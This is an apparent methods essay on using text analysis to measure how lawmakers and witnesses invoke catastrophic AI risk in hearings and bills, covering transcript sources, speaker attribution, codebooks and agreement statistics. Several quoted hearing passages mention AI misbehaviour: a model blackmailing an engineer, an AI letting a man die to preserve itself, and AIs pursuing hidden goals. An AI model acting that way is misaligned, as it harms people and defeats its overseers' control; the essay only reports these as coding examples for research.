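# Measuring AI risk framing in legislative hearings and bills with text analysis

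## Legislative records as data

Text analysis of legislative records means using software to count or label what lawmakers and their witnesses say, across far more speech than anyone could read. Studies of artificial intelligence mostly use it to measure how often lawmakers talk about the technology's risks and which risks they have in mind. Some lawmakers mean biased hiring software or lost jobs, while others mean catastrophic risk, which is the prospect of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction, whether through misuse or through the AI's own behaviour. Researchers, institutes and campaign groups publish the results, often as a single figure, such as the number of hearings in a year at which someone raised catastrophic risk.

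Whether a researcher can correctly say that a hearing invoked catastrophic risk depends a good deal on the records, whatever the method of analysis. It matters who was speaking, whether anyone transcribed the words, and whether the transcript has been published yet.

### The kinds of record

A hearing is a session at which a committee gathers information. According to GovInfo's *Congressional Hearings*, the guide to the US Government Publishing Office's online collection, committees usually hold hearings to collect opinions on proposed legislation, conduct an investigation, oversee a department or the implementation of a law, or explore a topic. Senate committees also use hearings to examine presidential nominees.

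Both members and witnesses speak at hearings. In the House, each member may question each witness for five minutes, and the two parties commonly take turns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). Witnesses are officials, executives, academics, campaigners and sometimes private citizens. The committee's chair has final say over whom to invite, as Ban, Park and You explain in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, though the minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day. Counts of what people say at hearings therefore partly reflect the chair's choice of witnesses. *How Are Politicians Informed?* also finds that committees rely more on think tanks, universities and government officials when they are not considering a bill, and more on unions, trade associations and membership groups when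 they are. An exploratory hearing on AI is therefore more likely to include someone who studies AI risk professionally, regardless of the members' own views.

Only members make floor speeches, which are addressed to the whole chamber and printed in the Congressional Record. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Rules and Manual* requires a substantially verbatim account but lets members, with the House's consent, add remarks they never spoke, in a distinctive typeface. Converting the page to plain text removes the typeface, and with it the distinction between spoken and added remarks.

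A committee report accompanies a bill when the committee sends it to the chamber. The committee uses the report to argue for the bill, and individual members may attach signed dissenting or additional views. A bill is a proposed law. It has sponsors but no speaker, and most of it consists of definitions and duties, so studying bills requires separate methods and collections, such as the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies.

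### From a transcript to a table

Software needs the records arranged in a table. Each row holds one passage, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a whole speaking turn, and the columns give the speaker, the speaker's role and party, and the date. The full set of texts selected for analysis is called the corpus.

Hearing transcripts don't mark speakers consistently, which makes those columns hard to fill in. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) presents a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings and reproduces a transcript excerpt that shows the problem. One line begins "Ms. Slotkin is now recognized" and is spoken by the chairman. The next begins "Ms. SLOTKIN.", in capitals, and starts the congresswoman's own remarks. Elsewhere in the excerpt, a speaker's name appears in ordinary type rather than capitals. A simple rule that splits the text wherever a line opens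 with a name would therefore attribute some remarks to the wrong person. Committees also vary in whether they print full names, titles or affiliations. To identify speakers, *C-QUERI* combines a language model that recognises names with hand-written rules, then matches the names against the hearing's list of participants and a separate database of members of Congress.

They checked 5,000 of the resulting speaking turns by hand and found 302 wrong, about 6%. In 226 of these, the software had combined two or more turns, and in the other 76 it had split a single turn. The error rate was much higher in the most recent Congress covered, the 117th (2021–2022), with 77 of 500 sampled turns wrong, than in the 112th (2011–2012), with 4 of 500. Combined turns are the worse fault for measuring risk framing because a witness's warning about extinction can be attributed to the member who asked the question,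 and that member is then wrongly counted as worried.

GovInfo stores the hearing date and the publication date in separate fields, and a chart that uses the wrong one can misdate a hearing by two years.

### Mention, topic, frame, stance

Suppose a member says, "People keep telling this committee that AI will end the human race, but what keeps me up at night is Beijing getting there first because we buried our own companies in paperwork."

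The sentence mentions extinction because it contains the words "end the human race", whatever the speaker means by them, but a search for "extinction" would miss it. Its topic is competition with China over AI, which is different from its frame. In a 1993 article, the political communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Most studies use this definition. In the invented sentence, the problem is losing a race and the cause is regulation. The remedy is unstated but clear. Another member could frame the same topic as a reason for a treaty.

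That leaves stance, meaning whether the speaker endorses, reports, questions or rejects the risk. Here the member reports other people's fear and dismisses it, so the passage mentions catastrophe within a frame that has nothing to do with it. A keyword count scores this mention the same as a plea to stop building the technology. That may be fine for tracking how far the idea has spread, but it doesn't measure concern.

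A speaker can also raise catastrophic risk without using an alarming keyword. For example, a committee that hears "We may build something we cannot switch off" is being warned about loss of control. A passage counts as an invocation if it presents catastrophic risk from AI as something to consider, whatever its wording.

### How to score a method

To find out whether a method catches invocations, researchers have trained people label a set of passages, the gold sample, and compare. Here are made-up results for 1,000 passages:

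| | Truly an invocation | Not an invocation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method flags it | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Method passes over it | 10 | 905 | 915 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of invocations, 50 in 1,000 or 5%. Recall is the share of true invocations that the method flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 40 of 85, or 47%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-invocations that the method flags by mistake, 45 of 950, or 4.7%. Many papers also report F1, which combines precision and recall in a single score that drops sharply if either is poor:

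F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 0.59

More than half the flags are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is under 5%, because non-invocations outnumber invocations by 19 to 1 here. Anyone who reports the number of flagged passages as the number of invocations will report 85 when there are 50. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 passages that the method gets right, is little help, because the method scores 94.5% and a method that never flagged anything would score 95%.

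It's easy to mix these measures up, even for people who use them all the time. Rudra and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell questions from answers, and report 291 correct out of 379. Their text treats the 379 as utterances that human labellers had marked as questions, which makes 77% the recall. The caption of their table treats the 379 as utterances that the classifier had marked as questions, which makes 77% the precision. The other measure is about 96% either way, so the classifier either misses many questions or invents many, and a reader can't tell which. (The table also adds up to 770 utterances, where the text has 800; the reported accuracy of 87% fits the smaller number.)

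### Where the texts come from, and what is missing

GovInfo is the basic source for US hearings. It holds a selection from the 104th Congress (1995–1996) onward. GovInfo says most transcripts appear two months to two years after the hearing, but some are never published. Under the House rules, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, a committee "may" print its testimony, which leaves the decision to the committee. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's website tells visitors to allow up to six months or a year. ProQuest's *Committee Hearings*, a guide to a commercial database, gives the same range as typical but mentions gaps of two years or more.

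As a result, nobody can yet count the AI hearings of 2026 from published transcripts. On a chart of these counts made in December 2026, the last bar is too short, and the one before it probably is too, so a careless reader will conclude that interest in AI is fading. Dividing the number of AI hearings by the total number of published transcripts for the same period helps if AI transcripts are published as quickly as others, which researchers would have to check.

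Congress.gov, the Library of Congress's legislative site, also offers hearing transcripts. The Library started with those from the 115th and 116th Congresses (2017–2020) and promised to add older ones over time (*New Committee Hearing Transcripts on Congress.gov*, 2020). The delay in publication still applies, since the site has the text only "when available".

Some hearing text is available sooner, but it is less reliable or less complete. House committees sometimes post raw transcripts. One from a March 2024 hearing carries a notice that statements "may be inaccurate, incomplete, or misattributed to the speaker" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). Witnesses' written statements come out sooner still, because House rules call for them to be online within a day of the appearance. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* page, for a hearing on frontier AI scheduled for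 10 December 2026, already lists four witnesses, with their testimony to follow. A corpus that relies on these statements for its latest months will include witnesses' prepared remarks but not members' questions. If it uses full transcripts for earlier years, the mix of speakers will change partway through the data.

Several teams have already collected legislative records. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 32,697 hearings from January 1997 to January 2024, with transcripts for 32,435 of them, and corrects inconsistent committee names in GovInfo's records. It leaves the transcripts as raw text, without separating speakers. The worst gap falls in the years that matter most for AI, around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the team found no transcripts for 2021 and 2022, which they attributed to the committee's preference for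 video during the pandemic, and only a few for 2023.

C-QUERI divides hearing transcripts by speaker. It covers 16,130 hearings and about 3.3 million speaking turns from the 108th to the 117th Congress. It includes only transcripts that were available in April 2022, so given the usual publication delay, its coverage of the final year or so must be thin. It is a good source for methods and for a baseline, but it can't be used to study the recent debate because it contains nothing from after ChatGPT's release.

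The dataset covering the longest period is Ban, Park and You's, with 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. It records who testified and sorts each witness's organisation into one of 18 types. Government officials make up 25% of the classified witnesses, corporations 9%, and think tanks and universities together 8%; about 3% of all witnesses have no recorded affiliation. The team's later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, gives slightly different totals of 731,810 witnesses and 74,077 published hearings from 1961 on, so it helps to state which version a study uses. A study of witnesses at AI hearings could use these data as a baseline for the usual mix of witnesses, but it would need new data for hearings after 2018.

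Outside the United States, the standard source is Hansard, the official report of the UK Parliament. Its reporters remove repetitions and correct obvious slips, but they publish within hours, much sooner than US hearing transcripts appear. Hansard's chamber debates are between parliamentarians. Outside experts speak to select committees, whose evidence Parliament publishes separately, so comparing Hansard debates with US hearings partly means comparing politicians with witnesses. ParlaMint, a European research project, puts debates from more than two dozen parliaments into a common format that identifies each speaker and their party. Its 2023 release consists of plenary debates, mostly from 2015 to 2022, so it also ends at about the time the current argument over AI begins. Researchers in Helsinki and Ljubljana have used automated methods to study UK debates on AI, but US hearings need more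 preparation before they can be studied in the same way.

### What to keep

A researcher has to decide which hearings are about AI. Selecting by title produces few false matches but misses many relevant hearings. A title search for "artificial intelligence" would miss the Homeland Security hearing just mentioned, which has "Frontier AI" in its title, and a hearing on nuclear command or biosecurity may spend an hour on AI without naming it in the title. Selecting by full text includes too many hearings, because the average CoCoHD transcript has 1,810 sentences and a single passing mention is enough for a match. Ban and colleagues count two hearings that mention "coronavirus" in all of 2019 and thirty-nine in February 2020 alone. The increase is real, but the counts don't separate hearings devoted to the virus from those where a senator mentioned it in passing. A sensible approach is probably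 to search the full text, require a minimum amount of discussion of AI, and publish that minimum.

The next decision is whether to keep whole speeches or only the sentences that name AI. Filtering by sentence removes most irrelevant text but still leaves a lot in. In their case study on energy, Hiray and colleagues started with over two million sentences, kept the roughly 160,000 that contained at least one of 100 energy-related words, and labelled 1,000 of these by hand. They judged 291 irrelevant. Filtering by sentence also loses context. It would drop "It could kill every one of us" because the sentence doesn't name AI, and a witness's "Yes, I do" can't be understood without the question. Whole speeches keep the context but mix subjects, since a member with five minutes may spend two of them on a local issue. For catastrophic risk, where meaning depends heavily on who is answering what,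 a speaking turn together with the one before it seems a better unit than a single sentence.

Members and witnesses need separate columns in the dataset and, usually, separate results. When a witness warns of extinction, the transcript shows that a committee heard the warning, but only a member's own words can show that a lawmaker took it up. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, counts witnesses, which is reasonable as long as readers don't treat the count as a measure of what Congress believes.

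Written material is the messiest part of a hearing record. Under House rules, witnesses submit a full statement beforehand and give only a brief summary aloud, and the published record usually prints both. A librarians' answer page, *How can I find transcripts on hearings*, notes that the prepared text tends to come straight after the spoken version, with "quite a lot of repetition", so a keyword count can count one warning twice. Appendices can also add words that nobody spoke at the hearing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), the record of an AI hearing on 9 April 2025, lists Reuters and Politico articles about tariffs among its printed contents, so a full-text search covers those too. Other committees print less. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), from an AI hearing that September, refers readers to another website for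 documents that members submitted. GovInfo's plain-text files also leave out scanned pages, which appear only in the PDF, so the number of "AI risk" hits for a hearing can depend on whether its documents were scanned.

Researchers can avoid most double counting by marking each passage as spoken or written and counting a witness's point only once. Dropping all written material would take less work but would be too crude, because witnesses often make the careful version of their argument in the prepared statement.

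### The roundtable of 16 April 2026

Some events that resemble hearings may never reach the corpus. On 16 April 2026, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a joint roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", where members questioned seven outside experts. The Office of Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026) came out on 9 April, giving the week's notice that a House hearing requires. But in the chair's opening statement, published as the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026), Burlison called the event an "informal discussion" and the experts "guests".

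That statement is about winning a competition with China. It comes closest to discussing danger from AI itself when it introduces a guest whose credits include a report on "frontier AI risks". A keyword search would count that biographical detail as a mention of risk. The page also gives the guest's name as "Bark Beall" of the "AI Policy Framework", while other coverage has Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, so software that matches speakers by name would count him as two people. Another guest, Robert Atkinson, heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026) opens his case with the claim that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would make the US economy 22% larger by 2045.

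*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that Rep. Dave Min's office reposted, says that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Atkinson replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and then urged serious federal funding for AI safety research. Crane, a member of Congress, was plainly invoking the risk of destruction. Atkinson's quoted sentence rejects that risk without naming AI, so a filter that keeps only sentences containing "AI" would drop it.

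Whether any of this enters the record depends on the committee. GovInfo describes a hearing as a committee session to obtain information and opinions, and the roundtable would fit that description. But its format makes it doubtful that it counts as a hearing. GovInfo's list of hearing types doesn't include roundtables, and the menu on the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* page lists hearings and roundtables separately. House Rule XI, as given in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Legislative Activities* for the 110th Congress (2007–2008), requires a substantially verbatim account for "a meeting or hearing transcript", and it isn't clear that an informal discussion is either a meeting or a hearing. Still, an informal format doesn't necessarily prevent publication as a hearing. The contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Modernizing the Congressional Support Agencies*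 (2021) include a section headed simply "Discussion", and the House published that event as a hearing.

If the Oversight Committee doesn't do the same, a corpus of published hearings won't include Crane's question. A researcher who relies on the official opening statement instead will conclude that the event was about economic rivalry, while press coverage will suggest it was about doom, because reporters pick the quotable lines. The same committee held another AI session of this kind, *Bipartisan Roundtable* (2025), the July before the April event. If someone can transcribe a recording, such events belong in the data under a separate label, so that readers can see the count with and without them.

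## Deciding when a speaker or a hearing invokes catastrophic risk

Crane's question at the April roundtable, about whether the country might be engineering its own destruction, is easy to label. Most passages are harder. A researcher with thousands of them needs a codebook, a set of written rules with examples that lets different people (or models) label the same passage the same way. For catastrophic risk, four questions do most of the work:

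1. Does the speaker treat AI as a source of the harm?
2. Is the harm catastrophic (mass death, lasting loss of control or extinction)?
3. By which route would it come: misuse, loss of control, or a war or race between states?
4. What is the speaker's stance on the risk?

If the answer to question 1 or 2 is "no", the text does not count as invoking catastrophic risk, however alarming its vocabulary. The route is only a label, and "unstated" is an acceptable answer. Stance is the hardest to code.

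### Source and severity

Question 1 is needed when a hearing covers several technologies, as in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). One witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that terrorists might create pathogens "both highly contagious and highly lethal". The passage describes mass death, but it fails Question 1 because Allen was talking about cheap gene editing rather than AI. A later passage passes because Allen said there that AI systems could assist in developing new pathogens that appear on no control list.

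AI counts as a source if it contributes to the harm in the speaker's own account, even if it doesn't act on its own. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a caution from the scholars Johnson and Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can mistake human autonomy, which drives technological harm, for the autonomy of machines. The caution has merit, but coders can't resolve the issue one passage at a time. If they counted only unprompted machine behaviour, they would exclude a terrorist's use of a chatbot. Asking who was ultimately responsible would exclude nearly every case, because people build and release these systems.

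Coding a passage as invoking catastrophic risk requires a minimum level of severity. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a hearing on AI held on 25 June 2025, contains two examples that fall below it. Representative Neal Dunn had read about an experiment in which a model made by the AI company Anthropic tried to blackmail an engineer, and worried that "my computer could turn on me and use my banking data". This describes a loss of control, but no deaths. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, brought up another experiment, in which an AI let a man die to save itself, but one imaginary death isn't a catastrophe either. Jeff Alstott of the research organisation RAND did describe a catastrophe when he told the 2023 Senate hearing that AI was heading towards the point where "a lone actor can cause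 a pandemic killing millions".

Some passages mention harms of different severity. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, for example, told the China committee that AI in the wrong hands could wreck electric grids, develop incurable viruses and empty every bank account in the world. The sensible convention is to code such a passage by the most severe harm it mentions.

Other speakers leave the severity unstated. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 about AI systems that pursue their own goals and hide it. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, feared that with more capable systems "we may not notice until it is too late". That sentence alone doesn't make clear what it would be too late for, and the words "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic" appear nowhere in the five-minute statement. But the rest of the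 statement describes AIs building their successors while humans depend on the AIs' own explanations to follow what is going on, which is lasting loss of control or close to it. Coders could easily rely on intuition in cases like this, so a codebook that allows inferred severity should make them record the sentence they inferred it from.

The choice between "catastrophic" and "existential" also changes the count. Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, written for ITIF, defines existential harms as those that would "annihilate humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but would fall well short of that definition. Two teams could read the same speeches with equal care and publish quite different numbers if one counted only existential harms and the other counted all catastrophic ones.

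### Route and stance

Omaar also gives three routes to existential harm: accidents, misuse and "structural disruptions". Omaar's example of a structural disruption is an AI that can find or assess an enemy's retaliatory weapons, which could upset nuclear deterrence and make war more likely. The three routes correspond fairly well to loss of control, misuse, and war or a race between states.

The race category needs the tightest wording, because American politicians often talk about an AI race with China and mostly mean that they want to win it. A mention of the race counts only if the speaker says that racing could end in catastrophe. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Ritchie Torres compared the pursuit of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to the race for the atomic bomb. Torres feared that another country would become the superpower and set the rules, which is a serious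 worry about national power but fails question 2. Beall, at the same hearing, wanted to "channel competition away from mutual destruction", which passes.

When coding stance, it helps to give coders a list of things speakers do instead of asking for an impression. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reproduces such instructions for people rating paragraphs from congressional hearings. Under these instructions, speech is "opinionized or grandstanding" if it praises or denounces someone, takes a position on a policy, or asks a question just to embarrass a witness. Objective description and genuine questions to experts count as factual or information-seeking. Procedural remarks fall into neither category.

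Those categories can't substitute for stance, because a sincere question can raise a catastrophic possibility and a grandstanding speech can concern something minor. A stance rule for catastrophic risk therefore needs its own definitions. Speakers endorse the risk if they present it as real or serious enough to act on, report it if they attribute it to others without adopting that view themselves, question it if they cast doubt on it, and reject it if they deny it. Asking a question about the risk does not by itself count as questioning it.

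A speaker who endorses the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk invokes that risk. A speaker who reports someone else's claim, or expresses doubt about it, invokes the risk only if they also present it to the audience as something to weigh. A flat rejection counts only as a mention.

### The rule on real passages

In his opening statement in June 2025, Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described it as "the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army". AI is the source of the harm and humanity is nearly extinct, but he is describing the plot of a film. A few sentences later, he said, "The nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress." He then argued that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until it is known to be safe. The passage counts as an invocation of catastrophic risk because these later statements endorse the warning.

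Krishnamoorthi said that China was making an all-out push to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". Grammatically, "which" refers to AGI, though he may well have meant China. Careful coders could disagree about which route to harm he was describing, so the codebook should let them record both.

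Representative Jill Tokuda's question at the same hearing is the clearest invocation by a member. Tokuda asked whether "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with. Under the instructions in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, this is probably information-seeking speech, but Tokuda takes the danger seriously throughout. Tokuda had introduced the subject as "a bit existential, if you will", which a hasty coder might mistake for a joke. Time had run out, so Tokuda asked for written answers, but the transcript has only a placeholder for them.

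Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, was much more guarded at a hearing in June 2023. "Some have even posited existential risks to the very nature of our society," she said (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). She is reporting other people's view, and its severity is unclear, since a threat to the nature of society could mean the end of democracy, mass unemployment or extinction. Lofgren may have had in mind the public statement about extinction that hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a few weeks earlier, but a coder has to go by what she said, so this counts as a mention.

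At the Senate hearing of September 2023, Maggie Hassan, who chaired it, said that Congress had paid less attention to "so-called catastrophic risks posed by AI", and gave the example of AI helping terrorists to develop unconventional weapons. She used "so-called" to introduce an unfamiliar term, although it usually signals disbelief, and went straight on to describe a plan for research into safer AI. The passage therefore endorses the risk and identifies misuse as the route. A count of senators who fear rogue AI should exclude it but include a later passage, in which Hassan extended the warning to powerful AI that "might behave in unintended ways", for instance if it one day runs critical infrastructure. A single label per speaker would miss one of these two concerns.

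Omaar's statement should get different labels for different passages, because it rejects doomsday rhetoric but leaves open whether the risk is real. It has a reputation as a rebuttal of doomsday talk, and much of it does attack that talk. For example, it compares fears of "God-like AI" with the old fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. A coder who read only that part would label the statement "rejects". But Omaar then observes that experts disagree, that policymakers can't know which side is right, and that they will therefore need to "contend with the potential risks of AGI". Omaar also proposes an institute to watch for the arrival of AGI, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life.

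In *AI Safety Debate*, a UK debate on 10 December 2025, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer noted that some colleagues "have spoken about the existential risk posed to humanity" and, in the same sentence, used the words "naive at best and dangerous at worst". He was calling naive the idea that hostile states would observe international protocols on AI. He was rejecting a remedy, though the sentence is easy to misread as mockery of the risk. Spencer reported the risk and moved on to defence, so the passage is a mention with a reported stance. A codebook needs to state that stance refers to the risk, not to anyone's plan for dealing with it.

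Speakers also sometimes mention threats to human existence while discussing something else. The US Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* (2023) records the hearing on 16 May 2023 at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of "the effect on jobs, which is really my biggest nightmare". Altman replied about jobs, so the exchange was about unemployment even though the statement Blumenthal read out was about human survival. Two months later, at the next hearing in the series, Blumenthal spoke of "potentially even human extinction". It is therefore reasonable to say that he was worried about extinction in July, but wrong to say so for May.

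When publishers call AI an existential threat to local newspapers, or members call China's progress an existential threat to American leadership, their statements fail question 2 in the same way, because the harm is to an industry or to a country's rank. Even very dramatic language about jobs can fail too. When the June 2025 hearing turned to unemployment, for example, Beall said that the industry's promise of a universal basic income and a digital utopia would end in "the gulag".

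A short remark can invoke catastrophic risk without naming it. In September 2026, after people inside Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat: "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." The quote mentions neither AI nor any harm, but it would be an endorsement if said in reply to a question about human extinction. This is another reason to code a remark together with whatever prompted it.

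### Labelling a whole hearing

Most published figures count hearings, so researchers have to combine passage labels into one label per hearing. The June 2025 hearing shows how much that label depends on how they are combined. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter issue from the same week, called the hearing "very AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming. It supported this with quotations and examples from seven members, but acknowledged that the main focus was beating China.

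The newsletter quotes Representative Dusty Johnson as saying that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", which reads there as fear of AI. In the transcript, Johnson goes on to say that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, concludes "We have got to win", and asks about the location of data centres. The quotation is accurate, but a selection of the most striking quotations gives a different picture of the hearing than the full transcript does.

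Here is how the label changes under different rules, using the passages discussed above:

| Rule | Does the hearing invoke catastrophic risk? | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any passage, by anyone | Yes | *The Matrix* is enough |
| At least three passages | Yes | Krishnamoorthi, Beall and Tokuda |
| At least 10% of the transcript | No | About 5% to 8% |
| Any passage by a member | Yes | Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda |
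| At least three members | Unclear | Depends on one more member |
| Stated subject | No | The subtitle is "Why U.S. AI Must Lead" |

The transcript's numbered lines give a rough measure of speaking time. Krishnamoorthi's passage, two stretches of Beall's opening statement and Tokuda's question take up about 96 of some 1,750 lines, or 5.5%. Representative Nathaniel Moran also asked about AI that does its own research and solves problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". Including that exchange and the witnesses' replies raises the share to nearly 8%. Moran is the possible third member in the table. Coders could disagree about whether to count him, because he never says what would happen if control failed. A 5% threshold would change the "no" to a "yes", and there's no obvious reason to prefer 10%.

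The share also depends on which remarks are counted in the total. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (2026), a study of floor speeches, excludes everything said by presiding officers, on the grounds that they mostly manage the agenda. This is sensible for floor speeches, but a committee chair also makes speeches. Excluding John Moolenaar, who chaired the June 2025 hearing, would raise the share only to about 6% and would delete his statement of the hearing's purpose. It would be better to remove only procedural remarks, whoever makes them.

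Software that starts a new passage at each speaker's name can inflate the passage count. The transcript prints Krishnamoorthi's name again after every poster and video, so this software will split his remarks on *The Matrix* and on safe release into separate passages. A member who showed enough posters and videos could reach a threshold of three passages alone. The floor-speech study divides long speeches into segments of about 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and merges any leftover shorter than 50 tokens with the segment before. Joining interrupted remarks back together and then dividing hearings the same way would make the passages more comparable.

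Rules that count only members' statements show what lawmakers think, which is what many readers want to know. But they leave out Kokotajlo's testimony altogether, and they depend on the transcript naming each speaker correctly. At one point in the June 2025 transcript, Johnson appears to answer his own question, beginning "Yes, sir". The speaker was almost certainly Beall. That answer was about data centres, so the error doesn't affect the count, but the same error in the exchange with Moran could have changed it.

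Classifying a hearing by its stated subject takes the least work, since nobody has to read the transcript, but it's probably the worst rule for detecting invocations. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) announces a hearing called "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery". This rule would classify the hearing as not invoking catastrophic risk, even if a witness spent five minutes on extinction. The title does show what the majority wanted to talk about, which is worth knowing separately.

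None of these rules suits every purpose. The any-passage rule supports the claim that a committee *heard* a warning, and the members-only rules support the claim that lawmakers *raised* it. Neither justifies calling the June 2025 event a hearing *on* catastrophic risk, because more than nine-tenths of it was about chips, energy, jobs and China. When software does the labelling under the any-passage rule, one wrongly flagged passage can change the label of the whole hearing, and a long hearing has hundreds of passages.

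### Do two coders agree?

A codebook is only useful if two people applying it separately reach similar results. The obvious measure of this, the percentage of passages they label the same way, is close to worthless for rare categories.

Suppose two coders each read 1,000 passages and each flag 20 as invocations. They have 12 flags in common:

| | Coder B flags it | Coder B doesn't | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
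| Coder A flags it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Coder A doesn't | 8 | 972 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two coders agree on 984 of the 1,000 passages, or 98.4%, but 972 of those are passages that neither coder flagged. At least one coder flagged the other 28 passages, and both flagged only 12 of those. If each coder had flagged as many passages as before but none in common, they would still have agreed on 96% of the passages.

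Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the coders did than chance. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected if each coder had scattered the same number of flags at random:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Each coder flags 2% of passages, so by chance both would flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of them and both would pass over 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Together that makes pₑ = 0.9608, and

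κ = (0.984 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0232 ÷ 0.0392 ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders' agreement was a little over halfway between the two.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 16 in 1,000, or 0.016. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if both coders' labels were pooled and paired at random. The pool holds 2,000 labels, 40 of them flags, so Dₑ = 2 × 40 × 1,960 ÷ (2,000 × 1,999) ≈ 0.0392. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.016 ÷ 0.0392, again about 0.59. The two measures are nearly equal in this simple case, but alpha also works with more than two coders, with passages that a coder skipped, and with ordered categories such as low, medium and high. Klaus Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions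 from anything between 0.667 and 0.80, so an alpha of 0.59 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

Comparing such figures across studies requires checking how common the category was in each. If half of the 1,000 passages had been invocations, the same 16 disagreements would have given a kappa of about 0.97. Researchers often fill the test set with likely passages, because otherwise coders would have to read many irrelevant ones to find 20 examples. This is reasonable, but the resulting kappa describes the enriched set and will usually make the codebook look more reliable than it is. Kappa is also imprecise when so few passages are flagged. For the example above, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.79, which runs from poor to nearly acceptable agreement.

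Calculating agreement separately for each of the four questions and then reading the disagreements is more informative than calculating one overall figure. If the coders disagree about Lofgren's phrase "very nature of our society", the definition of severity needs work, while disagreement about how to code Spencer means someone has confused the risk with the remedy.

### A close reading of six hearings

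Some patterns can't be found in any single passage. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the one where Blumenthal brought up jobs. The hearings total 15 hours and include testimony from 21 people. Leach marked statements of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos on the understandings of AI that speakers shared. Three stood out: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism".

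Senators tend to drop witnesses' caveats. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added: "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification. A coder who labels one passage at a time can't see this, because it requires comparing passages from different months. Warnings could change in the same way. A senator could turn a witness's "might" into "will", and counting invocations would not reveal the change.

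Leach also notices what speakers take for granted. At the second hearing, Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." A coder using the four questions would record that he endorsed the risk, but not that he was resigned to development continuing.

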